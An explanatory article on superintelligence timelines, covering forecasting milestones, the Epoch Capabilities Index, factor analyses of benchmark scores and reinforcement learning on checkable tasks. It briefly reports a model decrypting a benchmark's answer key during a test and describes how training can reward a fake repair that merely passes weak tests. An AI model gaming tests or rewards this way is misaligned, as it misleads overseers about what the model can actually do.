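# Timelines to superintelligence and whether AI progress is mainly improving usefulness

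## What superintelligence, general reasoning and usefulness mean here

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No publicly known system met that description in December 2026. Forecasts of when one will are called timelines. Some forecasters expect it within a year or so, while others think it is probably more than a decade away. Much of the disagreement is about what has improved in recent AI models. Some people think models are getting better at reasoning in general, and that the gains will spread to whatever people ask of them. Others think companies have made models more useful by training them on data aimed at particular jobs, checking answers automatically and building better software around them, while general reasoning has improved much less. A third group thinks this question matters less than it seems,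 because computers can largely check the results of AI research, so AI that excels at checkable work might build its own successors.

### The milestones that forecasters date

The older term, artificial general intelligence or AGI, has become too loose to put a date on. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the end of 2025, the writer Dean Ball suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, already met that definition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra replied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit. But Cotra did not think the word was worth arguing about, because people interpret phrases like "virtually all" in very different ways. Cotra proposes a different milestone, a population of AIs that could keep running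 and copying itself if every human died. This would require robots, power stations and chip factories as well as capable software.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, largely replaced the term AGI with a sequence of narrower milestones. The tests below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Each applies as if the AI arrived in the present day.

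| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Using 5% of the company's computing power, it matches the output of human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can replace the company's researchers too | Using 1% of the computing power, it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as skilled as the best researcher; it also passes the AC test |
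| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It does the same jobs, and its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

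The group also gives plainer definitions of the first two. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues.

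AC and SAR cover work in only one industry, so an AI could meet both standards and still be poor at teaching or tax law. TED-AI requires broad ability, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly. In the ordinary sense, superintelligence begins just above TED-AI, where the AI is better than the top experts by any margin. The AI Futures Project sets a much higher threshold for ASI. The group quantifies a similar gap for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median researcher, that AI would have to be nine above the median.

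Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, uses a test of power rather than breadth. He gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nothing slows development, as Patel reported in *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other milestones that people forecast, including the first large effects on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

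Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations, though the two descriptions sound almost alike. Vague terms also make predictions hard to assess. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before putting the chance at around 6%.

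A debate from November 2026 shows this effect. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives even odds of "full automation" by 2040. Some of this thirteen-year gap is real disagreement, but much of it plausibly comes from the difference in milestones, since full automation, on its ordinary reading, includes physical work and the replacement of people in actual jobs. Their forecasts were closer when both considered the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil at about 20%, and they agreed that the difference was not huge, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027, and to control robots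 that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The network learns about many subjects in the process, because knowing something about proofs, contracts or recipes makes it easier to predict their next lines. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

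The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well. In an earlier form, the score reflected human preferences, which helped turn base models into helpful assistants. Since late 2024, companies have relied heavily on a second form, in which a program grades the attempt by running code against tests or comparing an answer with a known solution. This form needs checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results can be scored easily and reliably, and mathematics and programming provide many of them. The drawback, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is that a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and be told only whether the result was right or wrong, not which step made the difference.

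Inference is the use of a finished model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce an answer. Earlier models answered almost immediately. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and can try an idea and discard it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answers immediately gives "a sugar cube". A reasoning model goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "a coffee bean". Developers can also use inference compute to make several separate attempts and keep the best. With both methods, the user pays for the extra compute on every question, whereas a company pays for a training run once.

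The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that make a model into a working agent. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or run a program, and the harness carries it out and returns the result so the model can continue. This may repeat hundreds of times. Changes to the harness can make a large difference to performance. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Anthropic raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.3% to 61.6% without changing its weights, by letting it write code to filter what its tools returned instead of reading all of it.

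### General reasoning and usefulness

General reasoning is the ability to solve kinds of problems a system was not specifically trained on. Usefulness is how much valuable work a system does in practice. Better general reasoning will usually make a system more useful, but usefulness can also grow for other reasons.

In a hypothetical case, a firm tests a model on 200 office tasks, such as reconciling invoices and drafting contracts from notes, and the model completes 30% of them. Six months later, its successor completes 60%. The firm has good reason to be pleased and may not care why the score doubled. The cause matters to a forecaster, though, because different causes lead to different expectations about unfamiliar work, such as drawing up a lifeboat station's duty roster under rules invented for the occasion.

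- The successor may have broader ability. Then it should also do better on the roster, though not necessarily twice as well, and most of the gain should survive a return to the old harness and a single attempt.
- The developer may have trained it on thousands of similar office tasks. The gain should then be large on close relatives of those tasks and shrink as the resemblance fades. On the roster the successor might do no better than the old model.
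- The harness may be better, say because it now opens spreadsheets without garbling them. The roster improves if garbled spreadsheets were the obstacle, and does not if the model misunderstood the rules. The old model should recover much of the gain when somebody puts it in the new harness.
- The successor may simply get more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 51% for two attempts and about 66% for three. Three tries and a reliable way to pick out the good one would more than account for the doubling. On the roster, extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets it right and something can recognise when it has. A model with no chance of success on one try has none on a hundred.

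In practice these causes interact, so their effects do not simply add up. Anthropic tested several models on BrowseComp with a harness feature that lets a model summarise its earlier work when it runs out of room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however generously Anthropic set the feature, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. The feature helped only models able to use it, so swapping harnesses between old and new models only approximately separates the model's contribution from the harness's. Targeted training can also be mistaken for general ability. If a developer trains a model on nearly every kind of office work, few unfamiliar tasks remain, and a customer may never notice that the model's underlying ability is narrow.

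Strong test results also don't always lead to useful work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems often perform worse in real conditions than in controlled tests, a problem it calls the evaluation gap. In late 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. Patel explained this partly by the fact that models do not learn on the job as a new employee does, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) still held that this limits their productivity.

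Adoption is also an awkward measure of progress, because it can jump even when models improve steadily. 80,000 Hours suggests that this may have happened in early 2026, when models became good enough to be worth deploying widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, which is strong evidence that programmers find it useful but weak evidence about general reasoning.

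An AI useful only for software and machine-learning experiments could qualify as an automated coder and perhaps as a SAR. Reaching TED-AI requires either reasoning that carries over to unfamiliar work or a way to cover nearly all kinds of cognitive work one at a time.

### How opinion swung in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, prompted a wave of short forecasts at the start of 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three. *AI 2027*, published in April, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Every forecast in its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman coding by that year. Readers often mistook the scenario for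 a confident prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the most likely year from the median, and gives two of its forecasters' medians for AGI as of April 2025: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland.

By the autumn, expected timelines had lengthened. 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to disappointed hopes that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier jobs. The new models reasoned better about equations but still could not book a flight or organise an event. Analysts also concluded that much of the improvement came from models thinking for longer, which is expensive to extend. The AI Futures Project found that its earlier forecasting model had not properly allowed for software improvements getting harder to find. Between the start of 2025 and January 2026, the forecast for strong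 AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035.

Measured capability had not slowed in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best available model's score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the models of late 2025 kept up the faster pace. The pessimism was about whether that pace could last.

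It did not last long either. In early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released major new coding models on the same day, and programmers began to report that agents were changing their work. That spring the AI Futures Project brought its medians for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. 80,000 Hours warned at the time that opinion tends to move further than the technology does. In August the forecasts got only slightly shorter, and the AI Futures Project (2026) stated that they assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

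Forecasts shifted most sharply in November, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows development substantially. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks forecasts have moved in the right direction but that people should have made much of that shift months earlier, and worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The METR estimate that prompted many of these changes measured how fast one company was improving its AI, which is work that a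 computer can check to an unusual degree. It doesn't show how well the same skills extend to other work.

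## The view that general reasoning is growing fast

People who hold this view point out that a new model that beats its predecessor at mathematics usually also does better at science questions, programming, chess puzzles and common-sense riddles. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model led. They think the simplest explanation is that each model has one broad ability, which every test partly measures and which is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this possibility the "deep" world. In a deep world, developers can improve a model only by raising its underlying ability, which makes it better at everything.

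If general reasoning is growing fast, gains should extend to work that nobody has tested, and superintelligence would mostly require more of the same progress. AI-written proofs of long-open mathematical problems also fit this view, as does a faster fall in pretraining loss (the error a base model makes when predicting unseen text). In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a related argument that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, so a model that has learned them well enough for several weeks of work should soon manage several months. Todd thought this was a possible explanation for the fast gains of spring 2026, but not the most likely one. A reader objected that junior programmers can handle tasks lasting weeks long before they can direct a huge project.

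### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025) and reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Few people could answer many of these questions outside their own subject, so the later score at least shows great breadth.

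The tools complicate the comparison. A model can use a search engine to look up obscure facts and run code to do long calculations without mistakes. Search can also turn up the answers to the test. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, during a test of web research, identified the benchmark a question came from and decrypted the answer key.

The best check would be to run Fable 5.2 on the same questions without tools, but tools probably don't explain most of the rise. Even if they added 20 points, somewhat more than the 16 that a better harness added to Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the score would still have risen from 8% to about 54%. High scores have also been measured by a tester other than the developers. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, Artificial Analysis (October 2026) reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a refined version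 with 1,000 questions. However, these are exam questions with known answers, so developers can train models on similar ones.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single exam can show that scores rise together across fields, and an exam stops distinguishing the best models once they score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids both problems by placing models that took different tests on one scale. It covers 264 models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and tests that involve chess puzzles, creative writing, using a computer, exploiting software flaws and doing paid freelance projects. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, which Todd guesses has more agentic and coding tasks.

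The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability *C*, which is its ECI. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores climb around that point.

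For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) gives an expected score of 72%. For WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, which gives 59%. At 162.5, roughly the ECI of Claude Fable 5, the same formula gives 97% and 80%. Above that level, ARC-AGI scores barely differ between models, while WeirdML scores still have some room to rise.

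A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the recorded scores, without using release dates or training compute. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI noted that, when the index launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete at a stated success rate.

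The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as thinking time, so extra inference compute can raise a model's ECI just as better reasoning can. The formula also assumes that models have a single general ability, so the existence of an ECI is not evidence that they do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number cannot fully describe a model. The evidence for a general ability is that the ECI predicts actual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average.

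### Whether the pace has changed

According to Epoch AI, the index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. This alone was not conclusive. Ho and colleagues' method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none, and the measured acceleration, a factor of 1.95, fell just short of their twofold threshold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provided better evidence by comparing four measures of progress. It found acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests, but not in an index built from WeirdML alone. Each of the three measures that accelerated was best described by two straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Epoch AI cautioned that these three measures rely heavily on mathematics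 and programming, fields where answers are easy to check and which companies have deliberately targeted.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models since September 2024 had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points would mean nearly three doublings a year. But the newer trend is a straight line, so the index shows that progress sped up in 2024 and has not clearly sped up again. The highest score in the data is 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 set in June 2026. No model released by mid-August beat it. The trend line had reached 164.5 by then, but a two-point gap is well within the usual scatter. The data do not include the models of autumn 2026.

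### How much one common factor explains

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. Factor analysis measures how strong such a pattern is. A researcher puts the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and finds the one number per model, called the first factor, that best reproduces the grid. If scores rise and fall together, this factor accounts for most of the variance. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it typically accounts for 40–60% in people.

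The share is higher for AI models. Krakauer analysed five well-known tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and code. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used twelve tests from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, four of which imitate paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also relied on Artificial Analysis, so its result is not fully independent of Zhu's. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks, such as writing stories.

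| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor | After removing the trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% | – |

These shares are only roughly comparable, because Zhu counts only the variance that the tests have in common. The creativity result supports the view especially well, since developers can't improve a model's stories simply by checking them against an answer key. AI judges graded some of the creative tasks, and scores could agree because a judge favored the same qualities on every task. But the factor also explained 73.6% of the variance on tasks scored by formula.

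Results on one set of tasks also predict results on others. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of 65 models to questions from 163 tasks. Using a model's answers to 16 questions, the paper's method could predict its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. The method, which combines a general ability with several narrower ones, did better than a version with a single ability.

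In Epoch AI's data, the first factor explains about half the variance. The second, which is only borderline significant, combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because a colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as a description of Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that newer Claude models still have this profile, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Krakauer's second factor instead separates tests of school arithmetic and short programs from tests of competition mathematics and graduate science.

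Researchers disagree about how many factors there are, partly because they use different samples and statistical rules. Zhu cites earlier studies that found between one and eight. In Zhu's own data, the tests that imitate paid work did not form a separate factor. Using three factors instead of one improved predictions of those scores by about 4% of their variance, but only with linear methods. Krakauer argues that models are becoming less general. On four tests, the first factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

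Some important qualities have not improved along with the scores. Kirgis reports that agents became much more accurate on a test of everyday research tasks, but their approach still varied about as much from one attempt to the next. More capable models also tended to answer wrongly more often when they could have declined. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI.

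### One ability, broad training or scale

Scores can rise together without a shared ability. If a company divided its training budget among thirty unrelated skills and doubled the budget every year, each new model would beat the last at all thirty. Factor analysis would then find one strong factor, even if training on contracts did nothing for chess. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world and points out that benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep world. It treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not automatically excel at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though developers might spend as much even if the training generalised well.

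Scale could also produce the pattern. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The factor disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model that accounts for size separately. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 openly available models, also found a general factor that rises reliably with size, although gains from scale on one benchmark sometimes came with losses on another. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. These accounted for about half the variation in the first factor, but most of the factor's share remained when Zhu removed the trend over time, so the pattern isn't only a result of newer models beating older ones.

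The objection about scale is the less damaging one. If larger models get better even at tasks nobody trained them for, that is one way a general ability could grow. Size also can't explain the whole rise in the ECI. Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, scores 142, while Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores 129 despite having about thirteen times as many parameters. Gemma's lead could still come from broad training aimed at the tested fields.

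Testing models on a new kind of task could help separate these explanations. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow general capability. To make a precise prediction with the ECI formula, researchers could keep the task private, estimate its difficulty and slope from older models' scores, and then predict newer models' scores from their ECIs. All the models would need the same harness and number of attempts. If one broad ability is growing, the newer models should score about as well as predicted. If broad training explains the gains, they should score below the predictions, then improve sharply once developers train on similar tasks, with little change on other tasks. To see how much scale contributes, researchers could compare models from different years with similar sizes and training compute.

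Outsiders can't easily tell which tasks are unusual, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of tasks. WeirdML roughly approximates a test on unusual tasks. Its scores kept rising after reasoning models arrived, but no faster than before, which is what one would expect if the acceleration on other benchmarks came partly from targeted training. But WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, which may have limited their scores. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

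## The view that progress is mainly better data, checking and tools

People who hold this view agree that models have improved enormously, but they think most of the recent gains came from data, automatic checks and software aimed at particular jobs. On this view, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, scores rise together on many tests because companies are working on many jobs at once.

This would explain why models' abilities are still so uneven. In November 2026 Patel pointed out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but can't replace the podcast's video editor. A person who could do the mathematics could presumably learn to edit an interview in a few weeks. It would also explain why companies buy reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a program scores the results. Barber and Denain, writing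 for Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. If skill carried over freely from one kind of work to another, much of this practice would be unnecessary.

The moderate version of this view is that most recent gains came from targeted work. The strong version is that current methods can't produce general ability, however much companies spend on them. Someone can accept the moderate version and still expect superintelligence soon, if they think targeted work will extend to new areas quickly enough.

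### Reinforcement learning on a coding exercise

Suppose a hotel website sometimes charges guests twice when they double-click the payment button. To turn this bug into a training exercise, a developer needs the code from before the repair, a written description of the problem and a verifier, which is a program that tests whether a repair works. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes coding exercises with these three parts.

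1. The model attempts the repair several times, say eight. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the code. The model reads files, edits them and submits its changes. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The verifier scores each attempt. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), it applies the permitted changes to a clean copy, rebuilds the application and runs the tests. These check that the new behaviour is right and that older features still work. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
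3. The training software compares each score with the others. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, each attempt gets an "advantage", equal to its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing attempt has about −0.58.
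4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts become less likely. Larger advantages cause larger adjustments.

Rare successes therefore have the largest advantages. If six of the eight attempts had passed, each success would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for generating coding exercises, keeps only those that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

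The model must therefore already have some ability. If it repairs the bug on 1% of attempts, it has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 47% chance in 64. Pretraining supplies the initial ability, reinforcement learning makes it more reliable, and the developer can then move on to harder exercises. Researchers are also looking for ways to help models learn more from failures. In *FC-SWE* (2026), after a failed repair, the model receives that repair and the verifier's feedback, then starts again from the original code.

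The model also learns from errors the tests miss. If the hotel's tests check only for double charges, the model could pass by disabling the payment button after one click, even for guests whose first payment failed. Training would reinforce this as strongly as a proper repair. *CodeMidas* cites earlier research in which larger sets of tests exposed faulty programs that the original tests had accepted.

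This practice takes a lot of computation but very little human time. Mechanize, a company that sells such exercises, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that 64 attempts at a long task will soon cost about $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. The estimate may be high, since it assumes $15 per million tokens (pieces of words), which is probably more than a developer pays to run its own model.

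### Why gains are largest where checking is cheap

A training run with 5,000 exercises and 64 attempts at each produces 320,000 results to grade. Software tests can do this automatically. If the exercises were contracts and a lawyer spent an hour grading each attempt, the work would take about 160 working years.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good solution is, and when a computer can check a solution in seconds, check many at once, give scores that closely track quality, and rank solutions instead of only marking them right or wrong. Wei gives diets as an example of something hard to verify. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that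 is healthy.

People can also make a task easier to check. A competition problem is much quicker to grade with an answer key, and a program is quicker to grade with thorough tests. So the set of checkable tasks can grow, though somebody has to do the preparation.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached much the same rule in *Verifiability* by comparing AI with earlier software. Programmers could already automate a task if they could specify every step, and he argues that AI lets them automate one if they can verify the result. The model must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. It improves at other tasks only if skills happen to carry over or it can imitate examples, which Karpathy considers weaker. This would explain why models improve quickly in mathematics and programming but lag at work that needs common sense or knowledge of a particular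 situation.

Wei's evidence for the rule is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But Wei also observes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Few well-known tests would therefore show slower progress on hard-to-check work. One of Karpathy's examples is also weak evidence. As Willison relates, Karpathy contrasted ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, with OpenAI's best coding agent, which can restructure a large program in an hour. Voice mode ran on a much older model, so the contrast is little evidence of how one model's ability varies across tasks. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives a fairer example, in which the same models that excel at code can give bad advice on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

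The rule also gives a reason to distrust benchmarks as measures of general ability. Benchmarks have to score answers reliably, so companies can easily build similar practice tasks. Karpathy says in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that this is why benchmarks lost much of their credibility that year.

However, training on checkable tasks can teach models more than how to do those tasks. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the same review, Karpathy says that models practising on mathematics and code developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. These strategies could plausibly help with a legal question too. The rule predicts where gains will be largest, but not how far they will spread.

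Google's AlphaEvolve is the clearest case of AI becoming more useful without becoming more general. It searches for the best solution to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Wei points out that a scientist who wants that answer doesn't care whether the system can solve anything else.

### Patel's argument from what companies buy

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel uses companies' spending to argue that models generalise poorly. Companies are paying to train models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would have little point if models could soon learn on the job. Companies therefore seem to expect models to keep learning poorly on the job. If that is right, Patel argues, then AGI, defined as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, is not close.

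Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this spending to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules for a computer. Companies now pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers. Millidge's timelines lengthened slightly because a system that needs so much carefully prepared teaching seems to lack the core of what makes people good learners.

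The most obvious reply is that building a skill in once may be cheaper than having each copy of an AI learn it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought practice versions of hundreds of websites for about $20,000 each, and a company can reuse them for later models. Five hundred would cost $10 million, or $1 per user for a product with ten million users. Even if an AI could learn any website in an hour, having millions of copies of it each spend that hour would be wasteful. A company whose AI learns very well might therefore buy the same training as a company whose AI learns poorly.

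Patel anticipated this reply and accepted it for common tools. But most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because laboratories prepare their slides differently and every job includes many small tasks like this one. Training a model separately for each task would cost more than it saved.

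This is a good argument that models need to learn on the job, but it no longer depends on what companies buy. Nobody sells a training course for one laboratory's slides, so these purchases don't show whether a model could learn that skill by itself.

Patel also asked why a company about to automate AI research would bother teaching its models to make PowerPoint slides. One plausible answer is that it needs customers to pay for the research. It may also be unsure when the research will succeed.

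A second reply, made by a reader in a comment on Patel's essay, is that many narrow skills may add up to a broad one. Pretraining on a vast range of text gave models a common-sense understanding of the world, and practice on a wide enough range of tasks might similarly teach them to act in unfamiliar situations. Even if it doesn't, a large group of AI agents could notice which skills they lack, build practice tasks and train on them. They might need a thousand times as much experience as a person but still learn a job sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it at once. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since the copies can't practise in a thousand different wars. The approach would also be hard to apply to the biologist's slides, because one laboratory may not produce enough examples.

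Patel had two other reasons for doubt. First, Patel thought slow adoption was an excuse for AI's limited use outside programming. Companies hire strangers all the time, so an AI as capable as a skilled worker, which could read all of a firm's records in minutes, should be easy to put to work. Second, pretraining had improved predictably with more computing power, but there was no comparable public trend for reinforcement learning. Patel cited Toby Ord's analysis suggesting that a gain like that between two generations of GPT would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning. That estimate relied on sparse data from OpenAI's early reasoning models.

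### Ng on piecemeal progress

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain and Coursera, makes a more limited argument in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He agrees that these models are more general than earlier AI, which might only predict house prices or play Go. Training on the public web taught them about a huge range of subjects. But once companies had used nearly all the open web, improvement became laborious. To make a model better at an unusual programming language or a specialised area of finance, researchers may have to find or generate data on that subject, remove poor text and duplicates, and rephrase what is left. To teach it to use a browser, they may have to build many simulated websites.

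Ng contrasts this with how people learn. An editor who has read far less than any model can often adopt a new writing style that models struggle with. People may manage this by learning continuously from feedback, by making better use of what they see, or in ways that nobody yet understands. The comparison is good evidence that better ways of learning exist, but it doesn't show that today's methods will stop working.

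Progress can also be piecemeal and fast. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) summarises an account by Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week correcting one failure in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand engineers could correct about 50,000 failures a year. Those corrections might cover a large part of office work if each also helped with similar tasks, but would cover much less if each helped with only one task.

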